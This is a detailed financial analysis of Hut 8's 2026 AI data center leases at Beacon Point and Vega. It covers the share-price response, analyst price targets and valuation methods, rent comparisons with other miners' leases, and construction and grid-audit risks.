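The quarterly results make it harder to isolate the lease's effect on the share price, but they probably didn't push the shares up. Moadel (2026) noted in *Hut 8 Surges 35%, Riot Platforms Climbs 13%* that revenue of $71.0 million was 11% below the $79.4 million analysts expected. The $253.1 million net loss came mostly from a fall in bitcoin's price, which investors already knew about.

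Press accounts differ on whether the loss was smaller or larger than forecast. Gill reported a loss of $0.12 a share, smaller than expected, while MarketBeat's *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Stock Price Expected to Rise* described a loss much larger than expected. The full net loss was about $2 a share, so the $0.12 figure must leave out most of the losses on digital assets.

In its results, Hut 8 said that it had cut the interest rate on its bitcoin-backed loan from 9% to 7% and that the River Bend bond would return $184 million of the company's own money. Both help shareholders, but they are small next to the $3.2 billion rise.

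The shares had already gained 31% before the announcement, between 8 April, when they closed at $61.43, and 5 May. If some investors bought in that period because they expected an AI lease at Beacon Point, the jump on 6 May understates the lease's value to investors.

Similar companies rose too. Riot Platforms, another miner moving into AI data centers, was up 13% at midday. Core Scientific gained 11%, according to ForkLog, though it had announced an acquisition. Subtracting 12 percentage points for the sector would leave Hut 8 with a rise of about 23%, or $2.1 billion. But Hut 8's lease may have helped lift the other miners, in which case subtracting their gains removes part of the lease's effect. A single day's prices can't show which influenced the other.

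### Needham's $128 and the other targets

A price target is an analyst's estimate of where a share will trade, usually in 12 months' time. Needham's analyst, John Todaro, raised his target for Hut 8 from $88 to $128 on 7 May and kept a "buy" rating. MarketBeat calculated a potential gain of 17.5% from the 6 May close. Gill put the gain at about 38%, which fits the next day's low of about $93.

Other brokerages moved in the same direction. The last column below shows the targets that Google Finance listed on 12 October.

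| Brokerage | Before the lease | After the lease | 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTIG | $90 | $115 | $150 |
| Piper Sandler | $93 | $127 | $143 |
| Needham | $88 | $128 | $138 |
| Canaccord | $70 | $130 | $130 |
| Citizens | $100 | $140 | $140 |
| Northland | $70 | $120 | $120 |

Jefferies was higher than all of these, with a target of $156 on 14 May that Google Finance still listed in October.

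Part of the May increase in analysts' price targets was catching up with the share price. Canaccord and Northland both recommended the shares, but their targets were $70 when the shares already traded at $80.51. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Canaccord Just Nearly Doubled Hut 8 Price Target to $130* (2026) similarly described the new target as bringing Wall Street up to date with the lease.

Average price targets can lag even further behind. MarketBeat's average was $83.94 on 7 May, well below the share price, because it still included targets from before the lease. According to The Block's *Benchmark sees ‘long pathway for growth’ in Hut 8* (2026), Benchmark kept its target at $85 until mid-July, then raised it to $165 after adding Beacon Point to its valuation.

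### How analysts build a target

Benchmark values Hut 8 by estimating what the leases are worth and adding the company's bitcoin and its stake in American Bitcoin. An analyst using this method may also add a value for power that has no tenant yet. Subtracting debt and dividing by the number of shares gives the target.

The lease is the hardest part to value. Property investors often divide a building's yearly income by the yield they require. With Beacon Point's first-year rent of $527 million, the $4.25 billion of notes and 112.5 million shares, the results are:

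| Required yield | Value of the building | Left after debt | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $8.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $40 |
| 7% | $7.5 billion | $3.3 billion | $29 |
| 8% | $6.6 billion | $2.3 billion | $21 |

Raising the yield from 6% to 8% lowers the building's value by a quarter but nearly halves the value per share, because the debt stays the same. Needham's $40 increase fits a 6% yield, and the market's rise on 6 May fits 7%. These matches may be coincidental. Press accounts of Todaro's May note don't describe the valuation method, and the table doesn't account for the wait until the building is finished.

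TIKR's *Hut 8 Stock Pops 10%* reports that Needham raised its target to $145 in July and pointed to net operating income of about $1.86 million per megawatt. That is the 15-year average, compared with about $1.50 million in the first year. At a 7% yield, valuing the first building on the average instead of first-year income would add about $16 a share, because the average includes rent increases that are still years away.

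The choice of yield depends partly on what kind of company an analyst thinks Hut 8 is. The Block's *Benchmark sees Hut 8 becoming a 'power-first data center REIT'* (2026) reported a further price target increase, to $195, after the second lease. A REIT is a company that owns rental property and pays out most of its income to shareholders. Investors accept a lower yield from a REIT with finished buildings and reliable tenants than from a developer, and Hut 8 was still a developer in July.

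The value per share also depends on the number of shares, which had grown to 123.3 million by October. The increase seems to have come partly from Coatue, an investment firm, converting a $150 million loan into shares, as Hut 8 had said it expected. With that many shares, the $4.5 billion in the first row would be worth $37 a share instead of $40.

Roth Capital Partners provides the most detailed public example. After the December lease at Vega, its analyst Bryan Baratian raised the price target from $95 to $123, according to *Hut 8 stock is down but not out, this analyst says* (Weatherbie, 2026). Baratian valued Vega at $17 a share, or about $2.1 billion, and expected first-year rent of $308 million. The cost estimates imply total spending of about $1.3 billion. If Baratian subtracted that spending from the value of the finished site, the site would be worth about $3.4 billion, or 11 times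 its first-year rent. That implies a yield of about 9%, a much more cautious assumption than the 6% that would explain Needham's increase.

Baratian was less cautious about power capacity without a tenant. The new target includes $11 a share for three other American Bitcoin sites with a combined 172 MW, assuming each has a 75% chance of conversion to AI. Roth had given such conversions no value before the Vega lease. The assumption adds about $1.3 billion to the valuation for sites where no AI customer had signed anything. The Vega lease makes those conversions more plausible, but 75% seems high on the evidence of one deal.

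Baratian also added $7 a share for an expansion at River Bend. The three additions total $35, but the target rose by only $28, so other parts of the valuation presumably fell. Roth puts the cost of building Beacon Point at $12.2 million per megawatt, above the range Genoot gave. For 352 MW, that comes to $4.3 billion, close to the size of the bond, so Roth's estimate probably includes interest and fees.

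### The sceptics

*Hut 8 Corp. (NASDAQ:HUT) Stock Now Rated “Buy” by Sell-Side Brokerages* (Kearing, 2026) reported that, of the 24 brokerages covering Hut 8 in early November, only one recommended selling the shares and one recommended holding them. Brokerages compete for fees from the companies they cover, so this near-unanimous support is weaker evidence than it seems.

Rothschild & Co Redburn was the most cautious of the firms with recent targets. It began coverage in September with a neutral rating and a $96 target, according to Stock Analysis' *Hut 8 Corp. (HUT)*. At the other end, Morgan Stanley had a $275 target in October. Both firms could see the same leases, so the gap must come largely from the yield they require and how they value the unleased power.

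Some investors were betting against the shares. Equibles put *short interest* at 13.5% of freely traded shares in October. Short interest is the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. That level is substantial, though some of those positions may offset other investments.

*A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure*, from the investment firm VanEck, estimated that miners had delivered only about a quarter of the capacity they had leased. VanEck expected investors to start paying more for delivery on time and on budget than for new contracts. This concern closely fits Hut 8, since most of its value depends on buildings that had yet to open.

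### From May to December

| Date | Share price | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | $80.51 | Last close before the first lease |
| 6 May | $108.94 | First Beacon Point lease |
| Probably early June | $133.02 | Highest close |
| 22 July | about $111 | Second Beacon Point lease |
| 20 August | $88.65 | |
| 12 October | $79.51 | |
| 30 October | about $66 | Sell-off in AI data center shares |
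| 5 November | $45.95 | Day after third-quarter results |
| 12 November | $61.97 | |
| 4 December | about $62 | Three days after the Vega lease |

The July lease was nearly identical to the first, but the shares rose much less. TIKR reported a gain of 10%, and The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Jumps 14% on $9.8 Billion Lease* put it at 14%. The gain added roughly $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion in market value, at most about half of the May rise.

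Investors had probably priced in part of the second lease in May, when a tenant with first call on the remaining space had just signed for half the campus. The July gain doesn't isolate the value of a lease either, because Hut 8 rose no more than its rivals. IREN rose 15% that day and Cipher 11%, after weeks in which investors had worried about a surplus of AI computing.

The shares then fell for most of the next three months. On 21 August they dropped from $88.65 to $80.86 (Griffin, *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Stock Price Down 8.8%*, 2026). In mid-October they lost about 10% in a day as bitcoin and AI infrastructure shares weakened (International Business Times, *Hut 8 Shares Fall 10 Percent*, 2026). A shortage of cash is an unlikely cause, because Hut 8 had secured a $1.07 billion bank credit line in September.

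Hut 8's shares had their worst day on 4 November, when the company reported its third-quarter results. Revenue was $71.1 million, 7.6% below forecasts. The shares were down 16.4% at $53 when Daodu (2026) wrote *Hut 8 Sold 3,102 Bitcoin to Buy Back $250 Million*, and they ended the day near $46, down about 28%. Most of the revenue came from bitcoin mining, so the shortfall was poor evidence about the leases. The wider market was also falling, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hut 8 (HUT) Stock Price, News & Analysis* showed the Nasdaq 100 down more than 5% around midday.

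Hut 8 had also misjudged the price. It had just spent $250 million buying back 3.3 million of its own shares at an average of about $75, and at the 5 November close they were worth about $97 million less. Glennan, the finance chief, argued that the price didn't reflect the company's contracted revenue. Some investors evidently agreed, because the shares rose 35% in the following week, the same gain as on 6 May. *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Stock Price Down 9.5%* (Ryder, 2026) reports that they then fell again, by 9.5% in early trading on 13 November.

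The Vega lease on 1 December didn't lift the shares for long, if at all. In Toronto they closed at C$91.66 on 3 December and C$84.11 the next day, according to Twelve Data. The lower price is about US$62 at May's exchange rate, almost exactly the 12 November price. It is also 23% below the C$109.47 that Twelve Data's *Historical data* lists for 5 May, so the shares had lost more than they gained in the jump.

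The rent and the cost of the debt were fixed, so that fall doesn't mean the lease had lost its value. Investors had become less willing to pay for distant income from AI data centers, and Hut 8 still owned a large amount of bitcoin.

The shares passed Needham's original $128 target within weeks, closing as high as $133.02, but had fallen to $62 by December. They would have to more than double by May 2027 to reach $128 again. Even Redburn's cautious $96 target was about 55% above the December price.

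Hut 8's shares fell 42% between 12 October and 5 November, but analysts cut their price targets by much less. *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Stock Gets Price Target Reduction from Wells Fargo* (Kearing, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo cut its target by 15%, from $175 to $148. Piper Sandler cut its target by 14%, to $123. Needham's latest target is less certain. Stock Alarm listed it as $145 in November, but still showed Wells Fargo's old target of $175, so the $138 on Google Finance is probably more reliable.

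Some lag is reasonable, because a target is supposed to reflect the value of the business, not market sentiment. But these targets depend on income still years away. Baratian, whose target was twice the share price, expected Hut 8 to lose $2.22 a share in 2027.

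## How the rent and terms compare with other data center leases

Beacon Point's rent is typical for a new AI data center. The tenant will pay about $125 per kilowatt of IT capacity per month in the first year. That is slightly less than Fluidstack will pay Hut 8 at River Bend, and probably slightly more than two large cloud companies pay other landlords. Hut 8's December 2026 lease at Vega has a much higher rent, probably because that site already has power.

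### Putting two leases on the same basis

Headline values are a poor guide to rent because leases differ in length and size. One example is Cipher's lease to Fluidstack at Barber Lake, Texas. It was originally valued at about $3 billion over 10 years, according to *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*, a notice from Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Cipher. The building has 168 MW of IT capacity and up to 244 MW of gross capacity, a measure roughly equivalent to what Hut 8 calls utility capacity.

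The Beacon Point lease averages $155 per kilowatt of IT capacity per month, 4% more than Barber Lake's $149. The Barber Lake figure is $3 billion divided by 10 years and 168 MW of IT capacity. Dividing by 244 MW instead lowers it to $102 and widens the gap to 51%, but then only the Beacon Point figure is based on IT capacity.

Beacon Point's lease is also five years longer, so its average rent includes more years of increases. Davis Polk's notice doesn't give Barber Lake's escalator, but the totals imply about 2.9% a year. Two five-year options would bring the Barber Lake lease's value to about $7 billion, so the tenant would pay about $4 billion in the second decade, a third more than in the first. With a 3% escalator, first-year rent at Barber Lake is about $130, and Beacon Point's is 4% lower.

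The length of a lease affects its total value even more than it affects its average rent. At the same starting rent, Hut 8 would have announced a $6.0 billion lease if Beacon Point's tenant had signed for 10 years and a $14.2 billion lease if it had signed for 20.

Cipher has since extended the Barber Lake lease to 20 years, which raised its contracted revenue to $9.1 billion, NewsBTC reported. Cipher had already added 39 MW in November 2025, for a total of 207 MW. The contract value has roughly tripled from the original $3 billion, but first-year rent per kilowatt, calculated in the same way, rose only from $130 to about $136. Most of the added value comes from years that the tenant could previously have declined.

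### The leases side by side

The table shows the terms of each lease as first signed. Rents are in dollars per kilowatt of IT capacity per month. The terms of the Amazon Web Services (AWS), Applied Digital and Riot leases come from the landlords' announcements. The first-year figures for AWS and Applied Digital are based on an assumed 3% escalator. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Site, landlord and date | Tenant | Guarantor | IT capacity | Base term | Base value | Escalator | Renewals | Average rent | First-year rent |
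|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon Point 1, Hut 8, May 2026 | Unnamed, rated AA− or higher | None announced | 352 MW | 15 years | $9.8 billion | 3% | Three of 5 years | $155 | $125 |
| Beacon Point 2, Hut 8, July 2026 | Same tenant | None announced | 352 MW | 15 years | $9.8 billion | 3% | Three of 5 years | $155 | $125 |
| River Bend, Hut 8, December 2025 | Fluidstack | Google | 245 MW | 15 years | $7.0 billion | 3% | Three of 5 years | $159 | $128 |
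| Vega, Hut 8, December 2026 | Unnamed AI developer | — | — | 18 years | $7.2 billion | 3% | Two of 10 years | — | — |
| Barber Lake, Cipher, September 2025 | Fluidstack | Google, for $1.4 billion | 168 MW | 10 years | $3.0 billion | About 3% (implied) | Two of 5 years | $149 | $130 |
| Black Pearl, Cipher, November 2025 | AWS | — | 207–223 MW (estimate) | 15 years | $5.5 billion | — | — | $137–$148 | $111–$119 |
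| Polaris Forge 2, Applied Digital, October 2025 | Unnamed investment-grade cloud company | — | 200 MW | About 15 years | $5.0 billion | — | — | $139 | $112 |
| Rockdale, Riot, January 2026 | AMD | — | 25 MW | 10 years | $311 million | About 3% (implied) | Three of 5 years | $104 | $90 |

### River Bend, where Google backs the rent

River Bend is the closest comparison because it has the same landlord, lease length, rent escalator and pattern of renewals. Its tenant, Fluidstack, is a young cloud company and much weaker than the tenant at Beacon Point, so Google agreed to cover the rent and property costs if Fluidstack fails to pay them (Hut 8, 2025). Google's parent, Alphabet, had credit ratings of AA+ and Aa2 at the time. The final user is the AI developer Anthropic, for which Fluidstack will run the computers (Hut 8, 2025). If the reports about Lambda are right, Anthropic will also use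 one of the two Beacon Point buildings. It would then be the final user of 597 of the 949 MW that Hut 8 had leased by July 2026, although a stronger company would owe or guarantee the rent at both sites.

River Bend's rent per kilowatt is about 3% higher than Beacon Point's, but Hut 8 seems to keep almost none of the difference. It expects average NOI of $454 million a year at River Bend, or about $154 per kilowatt per month, compared with $155 at Beacon Point. Hut 8 evidently bears more of the property costs in Louisiana, and the extra rent roughly pays for them. (The company also gives River Bend's total NOI as $6.9 billion, which works out at $460 million a year, or $156 per kilowatt. The comparison comes out much the same.)

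Hut 8 also planned a separate agreement with Fluidstack for running the River Bend data center, with a further guarantee from Google. This is close to what Clifford Chance recommends, and it can keep service disputes from affecting the rent. Hut 8's announcement of the second Beacon Point lease mentions no such agreement.

Google's guarantee of the River Bend lease covers only the 15-year base term. The renewals would add $10.7 billion to the lease's $7.0 billion, and Hut 8 would have to rely on Fluidstack's own credit for the added rent or obtain a new guarantee. At Beacon Point, the rated company itself would owe the renewal rent unless it had transferred the lease.

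Guarantees also vary widely in size. At Barber Lake, Google originally agreed to cover $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, enough to pay about the first five years of rent but less than half of the original total. A lease "backed by Google" can therefore leave a landlord with much more risk than Hut 8 has at River Bend.

### A second building at the same price

The second Beacon Point lease raised the campus's base-term value to $19.6 billion, or $50.2 billion if every option is exercised. It repeats the first lease's price, which slightly favors the tenant. The second building's first hall is due about nine months after the first building's, but its rent starts at the same level, so the second building's rent will stay about 2% lower on average. For Hut 8, the nine-month wait reduces the present value of that rent by about 6% at an 8% discount rate.

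The second lease doesn't show what a rival tenant would have paid, because the tenant's right of first offer may have meant there were no competing bids. But such a right doesn't normally force a landlord to repeat an old price, so Hut 8 could probably have asked for more. Either it didn't expect to get much more, or it preferred a quick agreement with a tenant it already knew.

### What other landlords charge

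Cipher announced its AWS lease as $5.5 billion for 300 MW over 15 years. The 300 MW is almost certainly gross capacity, since it equals the whole grid connection at Cipher's Black Pearl site. The range in the table comes from converting this to IT capacity using the gross-to-IT ratios at Barber Lake (1.45) and River Bend (1.35). First-year rent per MW of IT capacity is then 4% to 11% below Beacon Point's.

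Applied Digital, a data center developer, leased 200 MW of IT capacity in North Dakota to an unnamed cloud company for about $5.0 billion. The average rent is 10% below Beacon Point's. The first-year comparison is less certain because it depends on how fast the rent rises. If the rent never rose, the tenant would pay $139 from the start, more than the Beacon Point tenant pays in its first year.

Riot's lease to AMD, a chip designer that competes with Nvidia, is one of the few 2026 leases with public terms that an investment-grade company signed directly. The first-year rent is about $90 per kilowatt per month, well below the others. However, Riot was converting buildings at an old mining site and expected to spend only about $90 million, or $3.6 million per megawatt. First-year rent would be about 30% of that cost, compared with 14% to 17% at Beacon Point, where the building costs $9 million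 to $11 million per megawatt. Riot may therefore earn the better return despite its lower rent, although a 25 MW deal is weak evidence about a 352 MW building.

### Why Beacon Point's rent is near the middle

The strength of the tenant probably explains a small part of the differences. The two leases with Fluidstack start at $128 and $130 per kilowatt per month, while Beacon Point and the two large leases that cloud companies signed directly start at $111 to $125. A landlord can accept less rent from a strong tenant because lenders charge the landlord less interest. Hut 8's lower bond margin at Beacon Point saves about $8.5 million a year, or $2 per kilowatt per month, compared with a rent gap of about $3 between Beacon Point and River Bend. With so few leases, the pattern could also be chance.

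The division of costs also affects rent. A triple-net landlord can accept less because the tenant pays the property's taxes, insurance and maintenance. The buildings may also come with different equipment. A landlord that supplies all the cooling and electrical equipment, as Hut 8 does, needs more rent than one whose tenant installs part of it. Public summaries of the AWS and Applied Digital leases don't show how much of their lower rent comes from differences in equipment.

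A general rise in rents between the two signings is a more likely explanation for the gap with AWS than delivery dates. Cipher signed the AWS lease six months before Hut 8 signed the first one at Beacon Point. NewsBTC reported that rent at Black Pearl started in the third quarter of 2026, about a year before Beacon Point's first hall is due. Earlier delivery should have made Cipher's space more valuable, so delivery dates don't explain the gap. A rise in rents would also fit the lower price of Applied Digital's lease, which dates from October 2025.

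Genoot said Hut 8 could have pushed for another $5 or $10 per kilowatt on some deals. At Beacon Point, that would have raised the first-year rent to between $130 and $135 per kilowatt, similar to the rent at Barber Lake. A tenant might have paid it, but Hut 8 would then have been charging a company rated AA− or higher about as much as Cipher charges Fluidstack.

### The higher rent at Vega

In December Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease to "a developer of frontier AI models". The reported utility capacity is about 200 MW, but there is no figure for IT capacity, so the exact rent per kilowatt of IT capacity cannot be calculated. But it must be higher than at Beacon Point.

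The first-year rent is about $308 million, or $128 per kilowatt per month across all 200 MW. That is already slightly more than Beacon Point's $125, which is for IT capacity alone. Some of the 200 MW has to run the cooling, so the rent per kilowatt of IT capacity will be higher. If the building needs as much utility capacity per megawatt of IT capacity as River Bend or Beacon Point, it will have 141 to 148 MW for computers and a first-year rent of $173 to $182 per kilowatt per month, around 40% more than at Beacon Point.

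Speed is the most obvious reason. Vega's power is already connected, and Hut 8 aims to complete the project in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after signing. Beacon Point's tenant agreed to wait at least 14 months for the first building's first hall and at least 20 for the second building's. Computing capacity was also scarce when Hut 8 signed the Vega lease. EconoTimes reported at the end of November that the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chips had risen about 41%, to $3.10 an hour.

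The tenant's credit may also help explain the higher rent. In July, Hut 8 said that investment-grade companies leased or guaranteed all of its AI capacity. The reported terms of the Vega lease include neither a credit rating nor a guarantor. If the tenant is an AI developer without an investment-grade rating, part of the extra rent compensates Hut 8 for the risk that the tenant fails.

Hut 8 is also taking on more construction risk. One of its affiliates will design and build the data center, making this the company's first project of this kind without an outside construction manager such as Jacobs. If costs rise, Hut 8 may be unable to pass the increase on to anyone else.

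Hut 8 also has to move American Bitcoin's mining machines off the site. According to secwatch.observer, the two companies' revised agreement includes $25 million upfront, $25 million for removal and up to about $410.7 million in monthly payments over three years. Hut 8 presumably makes these payments, since it is taking the power back. The payments could total $461 million, or 6% of the base-term rent. Part of the money would stay within the group, because Hut 8 owns most of American Bitcoin.

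Vega looks more profitable than Beacon Point for its size. Roth's cost estimates imply that first-year rent would be about 24% of total spending at Vega and 12% at Beacon Point. If Roth's estimate for Vega left out the payments to American Bitcoin, adding them lowers Vega's figure to about 17%.

Hut 8 had no gigawatt of connected power to offer at Beacon Point in May, so the higher rent doesn't mean that it leased the site too cheaply. The higher rent does suggest that Hut 8 might have earned more from the second building if it had waited to lease it until the power was connected, but waiting would have meant starting construction without a tenant or starting much later.

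### Hut 8's four leases together

Hut 8's contracted rent grew fivefold in a year. Stockwatch (2026), which carried the first Beacon Point announcement, gives the totals for May. The May and July totals with options in the table below are sums of the individual leases.

| After the lease signed in | IT capacity | Utility capacity | Base-term value | With all options | Average annual NOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
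| December 2025 | 245 MW | 330 MW | $7.0 billion | $17.7 billion | $454 million |
| May 2026 | 597 MW | 830 MW | $16.8 billion | $42.8 billion | about $1.1 billion |
| July 2026 | 949 MW | 1,330 MW | $26.6 billion | $67.9 billion | more than $1.75 billion |
| December 2026 | — | about 1,530 MW | $35.4 billion | $89.1 billion | about $2.2 billion |

With River Bend's exact figures, the July total including options comes to $67.9 billion. The same leases totaled $67.8 billion in December, a difference within rounding. This makes it more likely that the unexplained $1.6 billion in December's base-term value comes from option years that became committed.

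The NOI figures also support a longer commitment. According to secwatch.observer, the Vega lease raised average NOI by 22%. An increase of $400 million is 23% of July's total, so the older leases' average must have risen slightly before Hut 8 added Vega. One more year on each Beacon Point lease would raise that average by about $20 million a year, because the added year has a higher rent than the average, and the increase from Vega would then round to 22%. Higher rent worth $1.6 billion over the existing terms would make the increase from Vega 21%. An extension at River Bend would fit the 22% equally well, so the figures don't show which tenant made the longer commitment.

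## Construction progress and when the rent begins

Beacon Point's tenant will probably pay nothing until Hut 8 hands over the first data hall, which is due in the third quarter of 2027. In July 2026 crews were still clearing farmland at the site. The schedule seems to have held through the autumn, although nearly all the evidence comes from Hut 8.

### The dates so far

| Milestone | Date Hut 8 has given | When it gave or repeated the date |
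|---|---|---|
| First grid power | First quarter of 2027 | May and July 2026 |
| First hall, first building | Third quarter of 2027 | May 2026 |
| First hall, second building | Second quarter of 2028 | July 2026 |

In its July announcement of the second lease, Hut 8 said that first power "remains on schedule". Hut 8 (2026) was less specific on its second-quarter call on 4 August. Genoot, the chief executive, called delivering River Bend and Beacon Point on time the company's "number one priority". He said that steel had been going up at River Bend since early June and that the building's foundations were due to be finished in August. On Beacon Point, he discussed the second lease and the bond but not the work at the site. River Bend is due first, so there was more to report there, but investors got less information for checking progress at Beacon Point.

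In November, Hut 8 said its third quarter "advances contracted projects toward delivery", which is too vague to confirm any date. The shares fell sharply after the results, and 24/7 Wall St. blamed the company's sale of bitcoin to buy back stock. Coverage of such a large fall would probably have mentioned a delay at Beacon Point, so the dates had most likely not moved.

The best outside evidence of progress comes from a critic of the project, Hector Gonzales of the Coastal Watch Association, a local environmental group. He flew over the site in July and described land that "they are clearing for the data center", according to Guajardo in *Company planning data center in Nueces County supports Abbott's audit*. Gonzales has no reason to make Hut 8 look on schedule, so his account is good evidence that work had started, though it also suggests that the work was at an early stage.

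River Bend is a rough guide to Beacon Point's schedule. Its steel began to go up in early June 2026, and its first hall is due in the second quarter of 2027. Beacon Point's first hall is due one quarter later, so at the same pace its steel would have to start going up by about early September 2026. That would be quick for a site where crews were still clearing land in July, but Gonzales may have seen them clearing ground for the second building while the first was further along.

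All of these dates are for the first hall in each building, but the last hall matters more for the total rent. *Hut 8*, a page in Baxtel's data center directory, lists expansions at the site through 2031, which would mean a very slow build. The analysts' forecast from S&P Global of $1.2 billion in data center revenue in 2028 suggests a faster one. River Bend and the first Beacon Point building would together bring in about $1.12 billion a year if the rent were spread evenly over the leases, so the forecast is hard to reach unless that building is nearly full from early in 2028.

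### From the power line to the first rent payment

Before rent can start, AEP Texas has to connect the site, and a substation has to lower the voltage to a level the building can use. The electrical and cooling equipment has to arrive, and Jacobs has to oversee the completion of a hall. Engineers then have to test the hall, and the tenant has to accept it. Much of this work can overlap, but the final tests can't begin until nearly everything else is ready.

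The site's location should help with the grid connection. Guajardo reports that it is across from the Lon C. Hill power station and near an AEP Texas substation. Building new lines and reaching agreements with landowners often cause delays, and a short connection requires less of both. The first hall needs only about 83 MW of utility capacity, a sixth of the building's 500 MW, so AEP Texas could supply it on time even if the rest came later.

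Hut 8 said in July that it had procured the equipment with the longest waiting times, which usually means large transformers, switchgear, backup generators and cooling systems. An order normally fixes the price and reserves a place in the factory's schedule, but the manufacturer can still deliver late. The design also includes batteries to reduce the effect of the building's load on grid voltage, which adds another system to install and test.

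Engineers usually test a data hall with load banks, large electric heaters that draw power and give off heat as computers would. They run the hall at full load, then cut the grid supply to check that the backup power takes over and the cooling keeps up. The cooling pipes must be filled with water before these tests. Hut 8 plans to bring that water in from outside the county, so a late delivery could delay the tests. Once the pipes are full, the local water supply should have little effect on the schedule.

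The tenant's engineers compare the test results with the standards in the lease. If they find a fault, the contractor fixes it and repeats the test. After accepting the hall, the tenant still has to install its racks, so if rent starts on delivery, it will pay for the hall before its computers run.

Under the published dates, the first hall is due three to nine months after first power. The gap is three months if power arrives on 31 March and the hall is due on 1 July. If power slipped by one quarter, the gap would be at most six months and could disappear.

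A late grid connection would be worse than a problem in one hall because it could delay all six. Each month of delay to the whole building would postpone about $44 million of first-year rent, while the project company would still owe about $22 million of interest.

### The state audit of data centers

On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott halted data center approvals until the state had audited the projects, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. The order went to the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, the grid operator. Developers had asked ERCOT to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand, roughly 90% of it for data centers. That total was more than five times the state's record peak.

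Texas's audit of its grid connection queue would cover about 250 to 300 projects with a combined 200 gigawatts of demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). The state could deny grid access to projects that failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community, Patel reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). The audit probably includes Beacon Point because it is a large data center that had not yet connected to the grid, but its signed agreement with AEP Texas may put it ahead of projects still waiting for one.

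ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026). If Beacon Point needs clearance before it can draw power, finishing the audit on time would leave Hut 8 up to three months before the end of the first quarter of 2027. If the audit ran into the spring, it could delay first power even if Hut 8 had done everything right.

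Genoot said on 10 August that the order was consistent with how Hut 8 develops sites and that the company applauded it. That is weak evidence, since a developer waiting for grid power would be unwise to complain. Hut 8's earlier disclosures, including the site's owner, power requirement and water plan, are stronger evidence. The company therefore seems unlikely to fail the audit for lack of disclosure, and a late decision is the more realistic risk.

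Local opposition could matter if it affected the audit or a permit. Gonzales objects to noise and light and expects the site's wastewater to go to the nearby O.N. Stevens plant, which is doubtful because that plant treats drinking water. Hut 8 also has local supporters, including the county sheriff, a school superintendent and the president of Del Mar College.

### Who pays if the building costs more

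The two public descriptions of the construction contract are not fully consistent. Baxtel lists Jacobs as "EPCM lead" (EPCM stands for engineering, procurement and construction management). Under a pure EPCM contract, the owner pays the actual cost of the work, but Clifford Chance's briefing describes a guaranteed maximum price.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Jacobs may have added a price ceiling to a management contract, or a separate builder working under Jacobs may have agreed to one. Clifford Chance was writing about how these deals protect lenders, so its description deserves more weight than a directory's label. Bondholders would also have been reluctant to fund nearly the whole cost of a building without a price limit.

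Suppose the ceiling is $3.2 billion. If labor and steel push the cost to $3.4 billion, the contractor pays the extra $200 million. If the cost rises by the same amount because the owner asked for stronger cooling, the ceiling normally rises too and the owner pays. Hut 8 might then recover the money from the tenant if the tenant requested the change.

The design of Beacon Point could change again, as Hut 8 has already redesigned the first building to hold more computing capacity. Equipment that the owner buys directly can also fall outside a builder's guarantee. If Hut 8 ordered the transformers itself and they arrived late, the contractor could ask for more time and perhaps more money.

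After fees and early interest, the bond leaves an estimated $3.7 billion to $3.85 billion for construction. The building would cost about $3.5 billion at the middle of Genoot's range, so costs could run 6% to 10% over that before Hut 8 had to decide whether to add its own money.

### What Hut 8 had spent by June

By the end of June 2026, Hut 8 had spent only a small part of the $7.5 billion it had raised in bonds for River Bend and Beacon Point, and it still held about $6.8 billion in restricted cash. Of the roughly $710 million difference, $184 million was due back to the parent company for earlier spending at River Bend, and about $80 million probably went to issuing the two bonds. That leaves around $450 million for construction and equipment at both campuses.

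The interest figures support an estimate of that size. US accounting rules let a company add interest to the cost of an unfinished building, but only in proportion to what the company has already spent on it. Hut 8 added $5.7 million of interest this way in the second quarter. At an annual rate of a little over 6%, that corresponds to average cumulative spending of about $370 million across its projects during the quarter.

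River Bend probably accounts for most of the $450 million, because its bond closed almost six weeks earlier and its steel was already going up. The heavy spending at Beacon Point was still to come. To finish a $3.5 billion building around the end of 2027, Hut 8 would have to spend $180 million to $195 million a month from July 2026. If restricted cash fell much more slowly than this, it would be an early sign of delay, although contractors often bill some time after doing the work.

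The second building was further behind. Finance chief Sean Glennan said in August that two of the three projects under construction were fully financed, and the third was Beacon Point's second phase. By November, 24/7 Wall St. listed about 1,330 MW of utility capacity as under construction, which matches all three buildings. The "under construction" label therefore covers both a building with steel in place and a site still being prepared.

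### Billions in leases, little rent

In October, Insider Monkey's *Hut 8 (HUT) Has $26.6B in Leases, but Where Is the Revenue?* raised a common objection. Hut 8's second-quarter revenue rose to $74.9 million from $41.3 million a year earlier, but $72.5 million of it came from computing. The digital infrastructure segment, which will collect the AI rent, brought in $1.3 million, about the same as a year earlier.

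The growth came from bitcoin. The group mined about 935 coins in the quarter, up from 308 a year earlier. It still made a net loss of $177.1 million, including a $138 million loss on digital assets. In the third quarter, total revenue slipped to $71.1 million.

Glennan answered that the segment still reflected its older business and would change once tenants took over the new halls. His explanation is limited but correct. No AI hall was due in 2026, so the lack of rent doesn't suggest that the leases are weak or that Hut 8 is late.

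The objection is more serious when it concerns Hut 8's ability to build. On the August call, the company's head of investor relations told Genoot that this was investors' biggest worry, since Hut 8 had never delivered projects of this size on such a timetable. Genoot replied that the company runs permitting, purchasing, site work and power delivery on a single schedule with conservative assumptions, and that it had repeatedly brought industrial-scale sites into operation.

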